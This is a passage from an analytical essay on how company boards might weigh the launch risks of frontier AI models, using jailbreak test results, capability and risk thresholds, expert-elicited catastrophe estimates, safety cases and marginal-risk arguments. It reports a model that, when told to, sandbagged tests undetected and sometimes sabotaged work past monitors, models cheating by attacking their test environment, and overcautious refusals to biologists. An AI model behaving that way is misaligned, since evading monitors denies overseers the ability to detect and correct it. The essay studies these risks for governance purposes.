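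| Option | Net value if the optimist is right | Net value if the pessimist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $190 million gain | $800 million loss |
| Launch with the safeguard | $169 million gain | $70 million gain |
| Don't launch | Nothing | Nothing |

With the safeguard, the optimist gives up $21 million and the pessimist no longer objects. More research could also resolve the disagreement. If both directors thought each estimate equally likely to be right, and no safeguard were available, a study that settled the question would be worth up to $95 million. With the safeguard available, the same study is worth only about $10 million, because the company can launch without knowing who is right.

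Real cases are harder, since the directors would also disagree about how well the safeguard works. The calculation is biased toward the launch because it counts a dollar of the company's gain as equal to a dollar of loss to strangers, who never agreed to take the risk and whom the company could not compensate for a $100 billion disaster.

### What a director could infer about Astra

OpenAI published enough test results for GPT-6 Astra to make a useful exercise. Suppose a director had to judge the model from these alone.

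OpenAI tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is much harder to trick. But if every attempt had a separate 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and further filters check what the model produces, so that calculation does not measure the actual danger. The director would need a result for the whole system, such as how long a skilled team takes to get a working attack out of it.

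OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Each gave the model a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The announcement does not give the number of tests, but the comparison would be convincing even with only ten. A model that tried to cheat as often as Sol would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through ten tests without trying.

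The director would learn far less about Astra's own failure rate from ten tests, since it could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few tests.) With 1,000 tests, the upper bound would be 0.3%. The director should ask how many tests were run and whether Astra could detect that it was in a trap.

The largest test simulated more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. This is probably the best of the evidence, because the sample is large and resembles real use. But the overview also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes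 carried out sabotage without being caught. Half as many flags could therefore mean half as much misbehaviour, or a smaller fall combined with worse detection. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

The results on ability are easier to interpret. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, which shows only the minimum it can do. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about.

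A director could reasonably conclude that Astra behaves better than Sol but could do more damage if misused. These figures don't give the probability of a serious attack or show whether Astra's better behaviour makes up for its greater ability. OpenAI judged that it did when deciding to release Astra.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. For example, a company might rule out any model that raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do.

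*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. It finds risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but much harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. It also says that regulators, rather than companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

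Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only written frameworks, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

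Researchers at SaferAI argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't see when the company relaxes it. They want each measure of danger paired with a measure of protection. For example, if a model can solve a given share of laboratory problems, its filter must stop a given share of attacks. The company should be able to explain why that pairing keeps the risk within its tolerance.

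A capability threshold can be precise without establishing how large the risk is, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. It counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI makes the field progress twice as fast. On a test built from problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, according to thezvi, and Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a model able to replace its researchers. Directors can track this score across models, but they still have to decide how dangerous the world becomes at 85% and whether 80% is much safer.

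Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe at each threshold. This standard suits a field where tests go out of date in months, but it leaves the people judging the argument to decide how strong it must be for each launch. Stelling and colleagues object to that discretion.

### Numbers from expert judgement

Where there are no records, analysts can break a disaster into steps and ask experts about each one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for an attacker working alone, combining past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean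 an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, or a cost of about $100 billion.

Unlike a test score, this estimate connects what a model can do in a laboratory exercise to expected deaths, but the connection is loose. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another abstract of the same work, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. Those figures imply about 2 million deaths per epidemic and a cost of roughly $12 million per death, compared with about 1.4 million deaths and $8 million in the first estimate.

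The two versions agree quite well by the standards of the subject, but they share a method and much of their reasoning, so their agreement does not test them against reality the way reactor accidents test reactor calculations.

SaferAI has built similar models for cyberattacks. Its researchers divide an attack into steps and ask experts how a given score on a hacking test would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. A simulation then combines the answers thousands of times to produce a range rather than a single figure. The range reflects how much the experts disagree, and will be too narrow if they all overlook the same thing.

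The intermediate estimates in models like these are more useful to a committee than the final number. If the total depends mostly on whether novices can grow a virus, the company knows which experiment to fund. If two experts' totals differ a hundredfold, the model can show that they disagree only about how many people would try. A director who sees only "$100 billion a year" misses this information and may trust the figure more than its makers do.

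### Safety cases

A safety case replaces a single numerical estimate of risk with an argument that people can challenge. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

Anthropic produced an early example in 2025, on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the 60-page analysis took six months, needed information from hundreds of people, and covered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. The finished document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

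The work showed that the company could no longer rely on the simplest argument, that its models were too weak to be dangerous. Bowman said that, without monitoring, current models could "do a lot of quite scary things". The company therefore had to rely on monitoring and on evidence about the models' behaviour, both of which are harder to establish.

A safety case lets directors see which claims the conclusion depends on. Its main drawback is that the people writing it usually start from the conclusion and look for support. Sixty pages of careful reasoning can also persuade readers more than it should, especially if they have only a week to read it. A committee can correct for this by paying a second team to write the best case against release. A company that launches a model every few weeks also cannot spend six months on a safety case for each one, so most launches would have to rely on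 an existing case and show that it still applies.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this approach to the whole company. Its 186 pages cover sabotage by AI models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The chapter on sabotage is the closest to a full safety case, with eight main claims and a separate list of reasons they might be wrong.

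The chapter breaks the risk into kinds of misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic has seen and some of which might exist undetected. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely the misbehaviour is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Multiplying the three would give the expected harm, but Anthropic has no figures to multiply and instead gives answers such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

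Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. Nobody has caught a model in serious sabotage, but this is good evidence that none has occurred only if that claim is right. Several other claims also depend on it. Anthropic acknowledges this. A committee would do well to spend most of its time on whether the models are bad at acting covertly.

In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage as "very low". It has since raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the year's incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought the argument itself probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was a sensible response to a surprise, but as thezvi points out, "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions. Two directors could both accept the rating while one has in mind 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000,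 and the shared word would hide the disagreement described in the example above.

The biology chapter does give numbers. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that any one hostile group seriously attempts to develop a new weapon far worse than Covid-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the combined risk from ten such groups.

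The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, although each of the three estimates spans a factor of ten or less. thezvi thinks several of them are too low, because large states have tried to build such weapons and laboratories have had accidents. Giving the estimates as numbers made them much easier to dispute than a word like "unlikely" would have been.

Outside review of the sabotage chapter was fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the argument can test its logic, but they can't easily discover evidence that its writers left out, which is the evidence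 that matters most for a claim about covert behaviour.

### The argument from marginal risk

A developer that can't show its model is safe may argue that the model adds little to existing dangers. This argument is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers can already use that one and withholding a second would mostly hurt honest users.

The argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available is weaker when those models are still under their makers' control. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and an attacker needs to get past only one company's filter. If each filter fails against this attacker 10% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds 27% of the time. Without the third company's model the figure would be 19%, so that company adds eight percentage points. If each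 filter instead fails 90% of the time, removing the third model lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 99.9% to 99%. Each company then adds less than one percentage point, so this measure can make a company look better when safeguards across the industry are worse.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies measuring themselves against competitors could weaken their standards together. Williams and Freund trace how such comparisons grew in Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also point out that such a clause rewards a company for arguing that its added risk is small even when it isn't.

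Anthropic's current policy defines the argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A committee should question whether those risks are unavoidable. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's progress speeds up its rivals, who copy its models' outputs, use its products and learn from its research what is possible. Anthropic's own releases therefore cause part of the danger from other companies' models, and an honest calculation would include that part.

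When the argument matters to a decision and Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the company must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Those duties mean the argument takes more work to use, but they don't stop a company from using it every time.

### Rules that need no precise number

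A committee can decide well without a reliable probability estimate if it chooses a decision rule before the launch team presents its case. Each rule has drawbacks, and members should understand them.

One option is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever tests can't rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Anthropic had earlier found that ruling out its research threshold took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Treating uncertain cases as crossed is cautious and easy to do. But as models improve and tests can no longer show which ones are below the threshold, the rule will apply to nearly every new model. The company then pays for heavy safeguards on some harmless models, biologists get refusals to ordinary questions, and staff may start to treat a crossed threshold as a formality.

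A committee can prefer steps it can reverse. For example, it might release a model to 1,000 vetted customers before a million unvetted users, with limits agreed beforehand, as in a clinical trial. This delays the full release and may reduce sales. It also makes people too confident about dangers that don't grow with the number of users, since a thief needs to steal the weights only once and a patient attacker may wait for the wider release.

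Requiring each model to behave no worse than the one it replaces is the easiest rule to test, because a comparison needs far fewer runs than an absolute bound. But the rule allows whatever risk the old model carried. If the new model fails half as often but people use it three times as much, there will be 50% more failures, and each failure may do more damage if the new model is more capable.

For the gravest harms, the committee could require safeguards good enough to satisfy its most worried qualified member. This protects against a majority that shares the same blind spot, but it also lets one person stop a launch just by giving a high enough risk estimate. That member should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen and what evidence would lower the estimate. If no evidence could lower it, the disagreement is about values, and the committee should openly vote on it as such.

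Under the strictest rule, the committee would refuse any release that could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe until an independent team had tried and failed to refute the safety case. This rule makes most sense for published weights and for models that could take over AI research, because the developer would have little chance to correct a mistake. It would sometimes delay a safe model, and with it the medicines or software people would have made using it. Nobody, including the people harmed by the delay, could ever prove to the committee that it had been unnecessary.
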